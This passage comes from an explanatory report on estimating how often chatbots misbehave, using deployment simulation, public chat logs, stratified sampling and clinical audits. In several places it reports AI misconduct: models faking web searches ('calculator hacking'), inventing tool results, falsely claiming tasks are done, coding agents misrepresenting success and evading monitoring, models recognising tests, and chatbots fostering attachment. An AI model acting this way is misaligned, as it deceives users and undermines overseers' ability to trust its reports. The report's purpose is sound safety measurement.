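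Developers can also link their traffic to what users report about themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues and surveyed over 4,000 users. They also ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT under different conditions for 28 days. Unlike a count of flagged conversations, such a trial can test whether a way of using the chatbot changes how people feel.

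Anthropic's sample covers only consumer use of Claude.ai, so it leaves out products that other companies build on Claude. Haiku also ruled out conversations as cases if the user had malicious intent, because the team thought that Claude should not empower such users. Those conversations remain in the denominator. This makes sense for a study of disempowerment, but it means that the results can't be used to estimate harmful use in general.

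The companies also decide what to count. OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and covered the most acute form of depression in its work on suicide. Its published rates don't cover eating disorders, for instance, but a missing figure doesn't mean that a problem is rare. OpenAI also warns that it will keep refining its categories, and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A lower suicide figure next time could therefore reflect a change in definition.

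Both companies have an interest in reporting low figures, but the evidence of bias is mixed. OpenAI published estimates that led to alarming headlines, and Anthropic reported that its users tended to prefer potentially disempowering conversations. More fundamentally, nobody else can repeat the measurement. Sharma and colleagues include two researchers from outside Anthropic, but according to the paper, an Anthropic employee designed and carried out all the experimental analysis. The team published its labelling instructions, so others can apply them to public logs or to other chatbots. That would test the instructions, but it wouldn't show whether 0.076% is right for Claude.ai.

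### Privacy and outside checks

Developers have strong reasons to restrict access to users' conversations. The conversations that matter most for these estimates include disclosures of abuse, descriptions of suicide attempts and accusations against named relatives. Removing names is not enough to make such material safe to publish, as the personal details that remain in WildChat show. Users who expected strangers to read their chats might also stop confiding in a chatbot, or confide in one with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's team states that it viewed no user data without permission, which limited how well it or anyone else could check the labels.

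Measuring the rate of false alarms directly would be intrusive. To show that a system wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of users, reviewers would have to read the messages of about 3,000 people who had shown no sign of risk. Checking the flags requires far less reading. If clinicians reviewed a random 300 of the users OpenAI flagged for suicidal planning, they could estimate the share of correct flags to within about 6 percentage points. That would show whether the 1.2 million are mostly real cases or mostly false alarms, but not how many cases the system missed.

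Independent clinicians could do this work on the company's own systems, with identifying details removed, and publish only the totals. Asking each user for consent would protect privacy better, but people in a crisis might be less likely to agree, and the sample would then have the same selection bias as the public logs.

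## Testing public and adversarial prompts against production rates

A developer that can see its own traffic can test other data sources against it. If a set of prompts produced bad replies about as often as ordinary use does, outsiders could estimate real rates without reading private chats. In 2026, OpenAI published tests of three sources: recent ChatGPT conversations, prompts it had picked for their difficulty, and WildChat, a set of conversations with people who shared their data in exchange for free access to a chatbot.

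### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI wants to know how often a new model will misbehave before anyone has used it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, make a forecast by replaying conversations that people had with the previous model. The procedure, called deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model.
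2. Cut each conversation off after the sampled message, keeping everything before it.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Have an LLM judge check the reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge, with the same instructions, to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose someone planned a trip with GPT-5.2 and then asked whether they needed a visa. The simulation would keep the earlier messages and GPT-5.2's answers to them, but replace the answer about the visa with a new one written by GPT-5.4.

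Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven cover content that OpenAI doesn't allow, such as harassment, and most of the others cover dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They assessed each reply separately. The sample leaves out temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the "production rates" describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

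### How far off the forecasts were

The team measures accuracy by multiplicative error, the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so an exact forecast has an error of 1. A forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies has an error of 2 if the actual rate is 20 or 5.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 shows why a ratio is useful for rare events. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000. The forecast was off by only 0.03 percentage points, but anyone who had planned for the predicted number of cases would have faced about 21 times as many.

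A ratio isn't meaningful if one of the rates is zero, so the team adds half a case to each count and one reply to each sample size. Zero cases in 200,000 replies then becomes a rate of 0.25 per 100,000. Ratios between very small counts can still be large by chance, since a behaviour with the same underlying rate in two samples could easily appear once in one and four times in the other.

Most forecasts were much more accurate than the one for calculator hacking. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. Half the forecasts were at least that close, so a typical forecast of 10 per 100,000 might correspond to an actual rate of 6.7 or 15.

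To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply to real conversations that people had had with it. Since these were the right conversations, any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation was the main cause of the largest misses, probably because the team generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5. Changes in what people asked from one model to the next therefore mattered less than the team had expected, although the models were only months apart and people used them in similar ways.

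OpenAI has since changed the software, which made it infeasible to check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median error of 1.2, but this figure compares simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own conversations. It therefore tests the simulation rather than a forecast made from an earlier model's traffic. OpenAI still uses the method, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts for OpenAI employees' use of the coding tool Codex.

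### Difficult prompts compared with ordinary traffic

The second source, which OpenAI calls Challenging Prompts, consists of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Real users wrote these prompts, unlike those in many curated safety datasets, so the main difference from ordinary traffic is that OpenAI selected them for their bad results. The figures that Williams and colleagues publish for GPT-5.4 show how much that selection matters:

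| Category | Bad replies to difficult prompts | Bad replies in production | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 0.039% | 150 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 0.004% | 350 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.011% | – |

No single correction factor would turn the first column into the second, because the ratio between them is about 20 times as large for graphic violence as for sexual content. The ranking also changes, with sexual content the most common problem in production but third on the difficult prompts. Part of the gap may come from ChatGPT's other safeguards, since OpenAI runs its difficult prompts on the model alone, according to the GPT-5.6 card.

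OpenAI uses these scores to compare models and doesn't present them as real-world rates. Williams and colleagues tested whether a model that does worse on the difficult prompts also does worse in ordinary use. They checked nine content categories across three model changes, for a total of 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the production rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation gave the correct direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%), close to the 50% expected from guessing.

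Violent wrongdoing is one case where the two methods gave opposite results. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the production rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted a fall, but the share of bad replies to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. A model can get worse on the small set of requests that earlier models handled badly and still get better on the much larger number that people ordinarily send.

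The simulation's advantage is less decisive than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were ties in the extremism category, where every model scored a perfect 0% and the test couldn't predict any change. Without those ties, the difficult prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases. Over all 27 comparisons, including those in which the rate barely moved, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. A developer doesn't know before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so it can't restrict its forecasts to the cases in which the simulation works best.

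The team also tried to convert scores on the difficult prompts into production rates. For each category, they fitted a line to the results for three earlier models and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Simulation was more accurate than this method in six of the nine categories. The largest multiplicative error was on extremism, where the predicted rate was 0.1 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 4.6. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no bad replies to the difficult prompts, so the predicted rate was only 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 11.4.

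Selecting for difficulty can also concentrate labelling mistakes. On the hate prompts, the share of replies the judge marked as bad rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI investigated and found that the result came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. A few such requests would have little effect on a random sample of all traffic, but they can dominate a small set of borderline cases.

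Another weakness of tests that researchers write themselves is that models can often recognise them. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of conversations from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for conversations simulated by replaying real chats, so this method seems to avoid most of the problem.

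Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how AI agents handle warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles in tests and in comparable real situations. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas test results would be too optimistic if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. An analyst therefore can't assume that a test gives either an upper or a lower limit on the rate in real use.

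### Assuming that nothing will change

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but it did slightly worse on average, although it did better in 11 of 20 categories. They scored each method by how surprising the actual number of cases would be if its forecast were right.

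Based on the published rates, the simulation and the assumption of no change both have a median multiplicative error of about 1.5, but their largest errors differ more. Assuming no change was never off by more than a factor of about 5, while the simulation's forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's actual rate of 11.0 was much closer.

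Simulation was useful when behaviour changed. The rate at which the model misstated or invented the results of its tools rose from 65.0 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 to 206.8 for GPT-5.4, and the simulation had predicted 198.2. Simulation was closer than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable categories. Assuming no change is often accurate, but it cannot predict that a release will make something worse.

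The test was also less rigorous than a forecast registered before release. The team registered its first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, but these didn't significantly outperform either the previous rates or the difficult prompts. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the production rates. After seeing those rates, the team found and corrected two mistakes in its comparison figures, and both corrections made simulation look worse. The remaining advantage over the difficult prompts is statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the team advises against calling it confirmatory.

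### WildChat as a substitute for private data

Outsiders can replay conversations from WildChat, which is public, but not ChatGPT's production traffic. The team took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in production. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When the team used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better in a given category, the prediction was right 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance.

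OpenAI replaced the old replies in WildChat with new ones, so this tests WildChat's prompts but not the rates of toxic GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies that earlier studies reported from the log. The test also covers only what models write, so it can't show whether WildChat users disclose secrets or mention suicidal thoughts as often as other people do.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a wider version of the test with 19 categories and five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. WildChat prompts separated common problems from rare ones well, though this was easier because the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. The prompts also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its production rate, even though the models in the original conversations did not do this, so old prompts can reveal faults particular to a new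 model.

Individual estimates were rougher, with 95% of them within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. If WildChat gives a rate of 10 per 100,000, the production rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110. A regulator could use such an estimate to decide which problems to examine more closely, but a newspaper that reported the 10 as ChatGPT's actual rate could be badly wrong.

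Some of the misbehaviour is easier to spot in the model's private reasoning than in its reply, for example when the model privately doubts something that it tells the user is certain. Companies rarely show this reasoning to outside researchers, but OpenAI's judge could read it. Sheahan and Carroll therefore repeated the analysis with the reasoning hidden. The average error for categories of this type rose from 3.6 to 4.0. The paper gives 2.5 and 3.1 because it covers three models and the post covers five. The error for one of these categories, concealed uncertainty, roughly tripled.

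### Conversations in which the model does the work

WildChat was least accurate for behaviour connected with agentic use, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including invented tool results, false promises to keep working in the background, and calculator hacking. Multiplicative errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the rest.

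That figure is hard to reconcile with the average of 3.6. Multiplicative error can't be below 1, so errors 37 times larger would average at least 37. Six of the eight categories behind the 3.6 belong to the agentic group, so a plain average across all eight would be at least 28. The 3.6 may be a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. Either way, the average alone doesn't show how far off some of the estimates were.

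The weakness is unsurprising given WildChat's content. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and in 3% the user writes only a single greeting. Conversations this short give a model few chances to misreport an hour of work on a user's files.

Researchers have started to collect more suitable data. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and others from staff at Transluce, a research organisation. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%. In ChatGPT, GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 0.26% of replies, but the rates are not directly comparable because a coding session can contain hundreds of steps. Nobody has yet compared SWE-chat with an AI developer's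 own coding traffic the way OpenAI compared WildChat with ChatGPT traffic.

Replaying such sessions is also harder than replaying a chat. The new model may try to edit a file or send a request, and letting an untested model do so on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the results of each action. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to some services. Another model was then shown a real and a simulated session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. The sessions came from OpenAI's own employees, so it is unclear how well the method would work on customers' projects.

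### Errors that the comparison cannot reveal

The same judge labels the simulated and real replies, so a mistake it makes on both can go unnoticed. Suppose the true rate of some behaviour is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 10 per 100,000 in production, and the judge wrongly flags another 20 per 100,000 in each. The measured rates are then 25 and 30, so the multiplicative error appears to be 1.2 when it is really 2. The measured production rate is also three times the true one.

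Missed cases can be even harder to notice. If the judge catches half the true cases in both the forecast data and the production data, both rates will be half what they should be, and the ratio between them won't change. A forecast can therefore match the measured production rate when both are too low.

OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier system cards, but some of the rates are so low that even a few false alarms could distort them. The judge flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 for self-harm. By the rule of three, reviewers would need to check about 81,000 harmless replies and find no false alarms to be confident that false alarms don't account for the whole rate.

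All the production rates come from OpenAI. WildChat may suit its models particularly well, because the log consists of conversations with older OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. But both tests are artificial, so their rankings could still differ from the order in real use. OpenAI can't check this for its competitors' models because it has no access to their traffic. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that their judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the order, but this doesn't rule out bias, because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

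Simulation also provides little information about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. It would take about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In these experiments, OpenAI did not expect to be able to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The limit is higher for behaviour that nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. Assuming their automated search would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. On a service with a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 29,000 times daily.

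### Sampling risky conversations and weighting them back

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to measure rarer failures, though they haven't tested it. Like the system that Dobi and colleagues describe for Pinterest, it samples more heavily where problems are likely and then corrects for the uneven sampling. The difference is that the analyst first divides the conversations into groups, or strata, by how risky they look.

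Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations to replay but can grade only about 100,000 replies. If the new model would fail in 100 of the 10 million, or 0.001%, a simple random sample of 100,000 would contain one failure on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Now suppose that a cheap classifier reads each conversation up to the point where the new model would reply, and marks 100,000 of them as high-risk. These include 90 of the 100 that would lead to a failure. The developer grades half of the high-risk group and 0.5% of the rest. A typical result would be:

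| Group | Conversations | Chance of selection | Replies graded | Failures found | Weight | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 45 | 2 | 90 |
| Other | 9,900,000 | 0.5% | 49,500 | 0 | 200 | 0 |

The weight is 1 divided by the chance of selection. Each failure found in the high-risk group counts as two, because the developer graded only half of that group. The weighted estimate is 90 failures in 10 million, or 0.0009%, close to the true rate. Without the weights, the estimate would be 45 in 99,500, or 0.045%, about 50 times too high.

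The estimate is uncertain, mainly because of the large group that looked safe. In about 1 in 20 samples, the developer would grade one of that group's 10 failures, which would count as 200 and raise the estimate to about 290. Over many samples, these occasional overestimates balance the more common slight underestimates, so the method is right on average. Its standard error is 46 failures, compared with 100 for a simple random sample of about the same size. As on Pinterest, a poor classifier wouldn't bias the result, as long as every conversation had some chance of selection.

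OpenAI already uses classifiers to choose conversations for safety tests. Its *Research and Releases* page describes one such method, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data. Such a sample can also yield a prevalence estimate if the developer sets and records each conversation's chance of selection before drawing the sample.

Curated datasets such as Aegis come without selection probabilities, as does OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, so an analyst can't weight their counts to estimate production rates. OpenAI's set also excludes conversations in which earlier models behaved well, so weighting can't account for a new model's failures in those conversations.

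## Clinical audits and studies with known users

A production rate measures how often a chatbot gives a certain kind of reply, but not who received it or what they did next. Suppose someone asks how to lose weight without a gym, and the chatbot suggests eating a little less, walking more and weighing themselves once or twice a week. This is reasonable advice for most adults, but it could trigger a relapse in a 17-year-old who has recently recovered from anorexia. A labeller who sees only the question and the reply can't tell which of them is asking.

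Researchers have dealt with this gap by inventing users whose circumstances they control, recruiting real users who share their history, and having clinicians read conversations.

### One reply, different users

The teenager is a fictional user in *Safe for Whom?*, an experiment in which Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put everyday questions about health and money to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as illness, debt and isolation.

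An LLM judge then scored each reply twice, from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). In context-blind scoring, it saw only the question and the reply. In context-aware scoring, it also saw the user's profile. Each time, it rated the likelihood of harm, the severity of harm and the adequacy of the reply's safeguards before giving an overall score. The mean scores for health advice were:

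| Model | Context-blind | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

The replies are the same in every column, but the score for highly vulnerable users drops by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". The score for financial advice drops similarly for this group.

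Part of the drop may come from the judge's instructions, which allowed it to subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with strong resources. That could explain up to about half of the two-point difference. But the instructions had no such rule for medium vulnerability, and health scores for that group still fell by 0.5 to 1 point. The team didn't check the judge's scores against experts' scores, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

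Users could reduce the risk by telling the chatbot more about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues also added up to five personal facts to each question. For highly vulnerable users asking Claude about health, adding the five facts that professionals considered most relevant reduced the gap between the two scores from 2.22 points to 1.44. Using the facts that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention gave results that were not significantly different from those with the professionals' choices, because the two lists were nearly the same.

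Invented users can show that context matters, but not how many real users resemble the teenager. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) has the same limit. It used a language model to play users with specified vulnerabilities in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. Each of the 30 user profiles had the same number of conversations, regardless of how common such people are among real users.

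### Real health conversations in four countries

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) applied both kinds of scoring to real users in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* They recruited 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a crowdsourcing site, and paid them in line with the local minimum wage. Participants reported their age and gender and uploaded their entire ChatGPT history after a program on their own computer removed names, email addresses and similar details.

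The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026. Of these, 15,555 conversations from 754 users were about health. An LLM judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, gave each reply a context-blind score on the scale from *Safe for Whom?* Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, and the researchers called it high-risk if that score was 3 or lower.

By this measure, the high-risk share of health conversations ranged from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan, and was about 22% overall. High-risk health conversations made up about 1.7% of all donated conversations. The rate is much higher when counted by user. In every country, more than half of those who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

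In each country, 40% to 48% of conversations about managing a condition were high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general health information. In one case, ChatGPT advised against tuberculosis screening for a baby exposed to the disease. In another, it suggested diet and exercise to someone with anaemia severe enough to need urgent care.

The high-risk share also rose with successive models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. In India, it rose from 10.9% to 28.9%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude only that the risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT. The rise may partly reflect conversation length, because each conversation is scored by its worst reply and longer conversations have more chances to contain a bad one. The researchers suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations, which could raise the rate even if individual replies were no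 worse.

### What changes when the judge knows the user

For the context-aware scores, a language model extracted lasting facts, such as illnesses, habits and family problems, from each user's earlier conversations. The judge then scored the replies again using this profile. This was possible for 5,657 health conversations from 427 users, because the others had no earlier conversation that revealed anything relevant.

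The high-risk share of these conversations rose from 29.3% to 44.9%. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| Context-blind rating | High-risk with profile | Low-risk with profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1,510 | 150 | 1,660 |
| Low-risk | 1,030 | 2,970 | 4,000 |

Of the conversations the judge rated low-risk without the profile, it rated 25.8% high-risk with the profile. This share was nearly the same in all four countries. Far fewer conversations changed from high-risk to low-risk.

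One Indian user received a plan for heavy strength training. The plan scored 6 without context about the user, but the score fell to 1 given the user's earlier mention of surgery on the small intestine, because such exercise could cause a hernia or internal tearing. A Brazilian user received seemingly harmless advice about growing closer to a relative who, according to the user's profile, had abused them as a child.

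The 44.9% applies only to conversations with a profile, not to health conversations in general. Scored without context, 29% of these conversations were already high-risk, compared with about 18% of the rest. If profiles would not have changed the scores of the rest, the high-risk share for all 15,555 conversations would be about 28% instead of 22%. The true effect could be larger, since a user who has never told ChatGPT about an illness may still have one.

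The judge's instructions again allowed it to deduct a point for highly vulnerable users. This matters more here than in *Safe for Whom?*, because one point can lower a score from 4, which is low risk, to 3, which is high risk. In defence of their result, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that both sets of instructions used the same scales for likelihood, severity and safeguards, and that all three ratings moved towards greater risk. Changes in these ratings also account for 87.5% of the variation in how much the overall score changed.

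This is good evidence that the profiles affected the judge's assessment of harm, but it doesn't show how many conversations crossed the line because of the one-point deduction. Of the 1,757 conversations with a context-blind score of 7, 11.4% (about 200) fell to 3 or lower, which the deduction can't explain. An unknown number of the other 830 or so that crossed the line would have stayed above it without the rule. Scoring the same conversations again without the rule would show how many.

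The profiles may also contain errors. The model that extracted facts was instructed to treat everything in a conversation as describing the same user, but only 46% to 64% of the health conversations were clearly about the user's own health. Someone who often asks about their mother's diabetes could end up with diabetes in their own profile, and ordinary dietary advice might then look dangerous.

To check the context-blind scores, one of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each. This shows the ratings were not arbitrary, but someone looking for the reason behind a high-risk rating is likely to find one. The researcher also didn't check the context-aware scores or look for risky replies that the judge had missed.

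### Clinicians' audit of Ash

*Beyond Simulations* is a January 2026 audit in which clinicians judged real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the paper's six authors and has funded the research of a fifth.

Ash has two safeguards for users who mention suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The chatbot should offer crisis resources, such as the 988 helpline in the United States. A separate classifier reads the user's messages and can display a banner with similar information. The audit looked for conversations in which both had failed.

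The team drew 10,000 random conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. The team had calibrated an LLM judge against psychologists' ratings, and this judge read each conversation four times. It also received a summary of the user's background and earlier sessions. If the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had missed, two psychologists reviewed it and a third settled any disagreement.

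| Stage | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Confirmed by clinicians among the rest | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The fall in flagged conversations from September to December mostly reflects a change in the flagging rule. In September, a conversation counted if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. That left the psychologists with too many conversations to review, so the team required three flags in December. Under the December rule, the judge would have flagged 258 conversations in September.

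All three failures involved self-harm rather than suicidal thoughts. *Beyond Simulations* reports the failure rate as 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Other denominators give very different rates:

| Denominator | Conversations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled conversations | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
| Caught by the classifier or confirmed by clinicians | 536 | 0.56% |
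| Confirmed by clinicians | 80 | 3.75% |

In 264 of the 800 conversations, clinicians found no suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so Ash had nothing to miss. The paper's methods section defines the main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed cases in which the user received no crisis resources, which would be 3.75%. But clinicians reviewed only conversations that the classifier had missed, so this is the chatbot's failure rate when the classifier had already failed. The 0.56% figure is closest to the share of at-risk conversations in which both failed, provided that the classifier's 456 detections were correct and the judge missed few cases.

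### The limit on what the Ash audit missed

To look for cases the judge had missed, the team had clinicians review 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000, without showing them the judge's or the classifier's results. The clinicians found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of the 600 (1%), and Ash had offered crisis resources in all 6. The judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 of the other 594 conversations. Its sensitivity was therefore 100%, but with only 6 cases, the 95% interval runs from 54% to 100%.

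With no failures in 600 conversations, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.50% for the share of all conversations in which a user at risk received no crisis resources. Only 6 of the conversations, about 1%, involved such a risk, which is too few to say much about how reliably Ash responds to users at risk. If Ash failed to provide crisis resources in 39% of such conversations, there would be about a 5% chance of six successes in a row.

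*Beyond Simulations* describes the 0.50% limit as similar in size to the 0.38% failure rate, but the two can't be meaningfully compared because the limit is a share of all conversations and the failure rate is a share of flagged ones.

The paper also adjusts the three known failures for cases the judge may have missed, and estimates 3 to 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. This assumes that Ash responded equally well to the cases the judge caught and those it missed. Someone who hints at self-harm too indirectly for the judge to notice may also be harder for Ash to understand, in which case the number of failures would be higher.

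A user's history can make indirect language easier to interpret. One Ash user had explained a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and different levels of risk. When the user later mentioned only the symbols, the classifier missed the meaning, but the chatbot recognised the code and offered crisis resources.

The three failures also show that offering a helpline is an imperfect measure of safety. In one, Ash got the user to promise to contact another person but gave no number. In another, it calmed the user without mentioning crisis resources, and the user wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away. Counting both as failures applies the rule consistently, but the second user may have been better off than someone who received a helpline number and never called it.

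### Measuring risk when the outcome is unknown

None of these studies followed users to find out whether they came to harm. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say their scores measure risk, not actual harm, and the Ash audit recorded only whether users received crisis resources.

Akpinar and colleagues argue for measuring risk instead of harm. They chose eight chatbot behaviors that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. In four of them, the chatbot claims to be conscious, to have emotions, to have a body or to have lived a human life. The other four are encouraging attachment to itself, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising unconditional agreement and helping to violate someone's privacy.

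To build detectors, the team generated 47,062 chatbot replies using prompts designed to provoke these behaviours. They tested the detectors on replies that a person had labelled:

| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| LLM judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Classifier, then judge | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

Averaged across the eight behaviours, the combined detector missed about a quarter of the true cases, and about one in seven of its flags was wrong. All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58. Such claims are hard to identify because the definition excludes conventional phrases such as "I'm happy to help" but includes statements such as "I miss you".

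The scores are based on one person's labels. The team also deliberately included a higher share of positive cases than ordinary traffic would contain, so precision would probably be lower in ordinary use.

The detectors read only the chatbot's replies, so a company could use them without analysing what users disclose. But without that information, they can't distinguish between a teenager recovering from anorexia and any other user who wants to lose weight. They are better suited to behaviours that a developer wants to limit for everyone, such as a chatbot asking a user not to leave because it would be lonely.

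Counting these behaviours over a whole conversation is more informative than a rate per reply. In conversations from people whose chats showed signs of delusion, a chatbot that had just encouraged attachment was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next reply. The same overall rate could therefore come from many users who each see one such reply or from a few who see them repeatedly. To find out which patterns lead to harm, researchers would need to follow users over time and measure their wellbeing separately.

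### Better information from fewer people

Studies with more information about each user have smaller and less typical samples. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's context-aware results come from 427 crowdworkers who were willing to sell their chat histories. Brazilian users made up a quarter of this group but contributed nearly half of the conversations. Among the Indian participants with health conversations, 76% were men and 57% were aged 18 to 25. The researchers warn against reading their rates as national prevalence. People with the most sensitive histories may also have declined to take part or deleted some conversations before exporting the rest.

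Ash users chose a mental health product, and those in the audit also chose to share their data. They may be more distressed than other chatbot users, or more trusting of the company. The 1% of conversations with signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm can't be compared directly with OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning, because that estimate covers a different population and counts users rather than conversations.

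The ChatGPT study is also easier for outsiders to check than the Ash study. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella didn't need OpenAI's permission, and they published their labels for each conversation along with users' demographics. Slingshot's transcripts are too sensitive to release, so readers have to rely on the company's account of what its clinicians found. However, psychologists reviewed the Ash conversations, while a language model produced all the safety scores in the ChatGPT study.

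A larger clinical review would make the Ash result much more informative. To be 95% confident that Ash fails to offer crisis resources in fewer than 10% of at-risk conversations, clinicians would need to see 29 such conversations without a failure. If 1% of conversations are at-risk, they would need to read about 2,900 random conversations instead of 600. A larger review would still not show how Ash responds to users who declined to share their data. Slingshot could give some idea of the difference by publishing how many users declined and how often its classifier displayed the crisis banner in each group.

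## Incident records and transcripts from people who report harm

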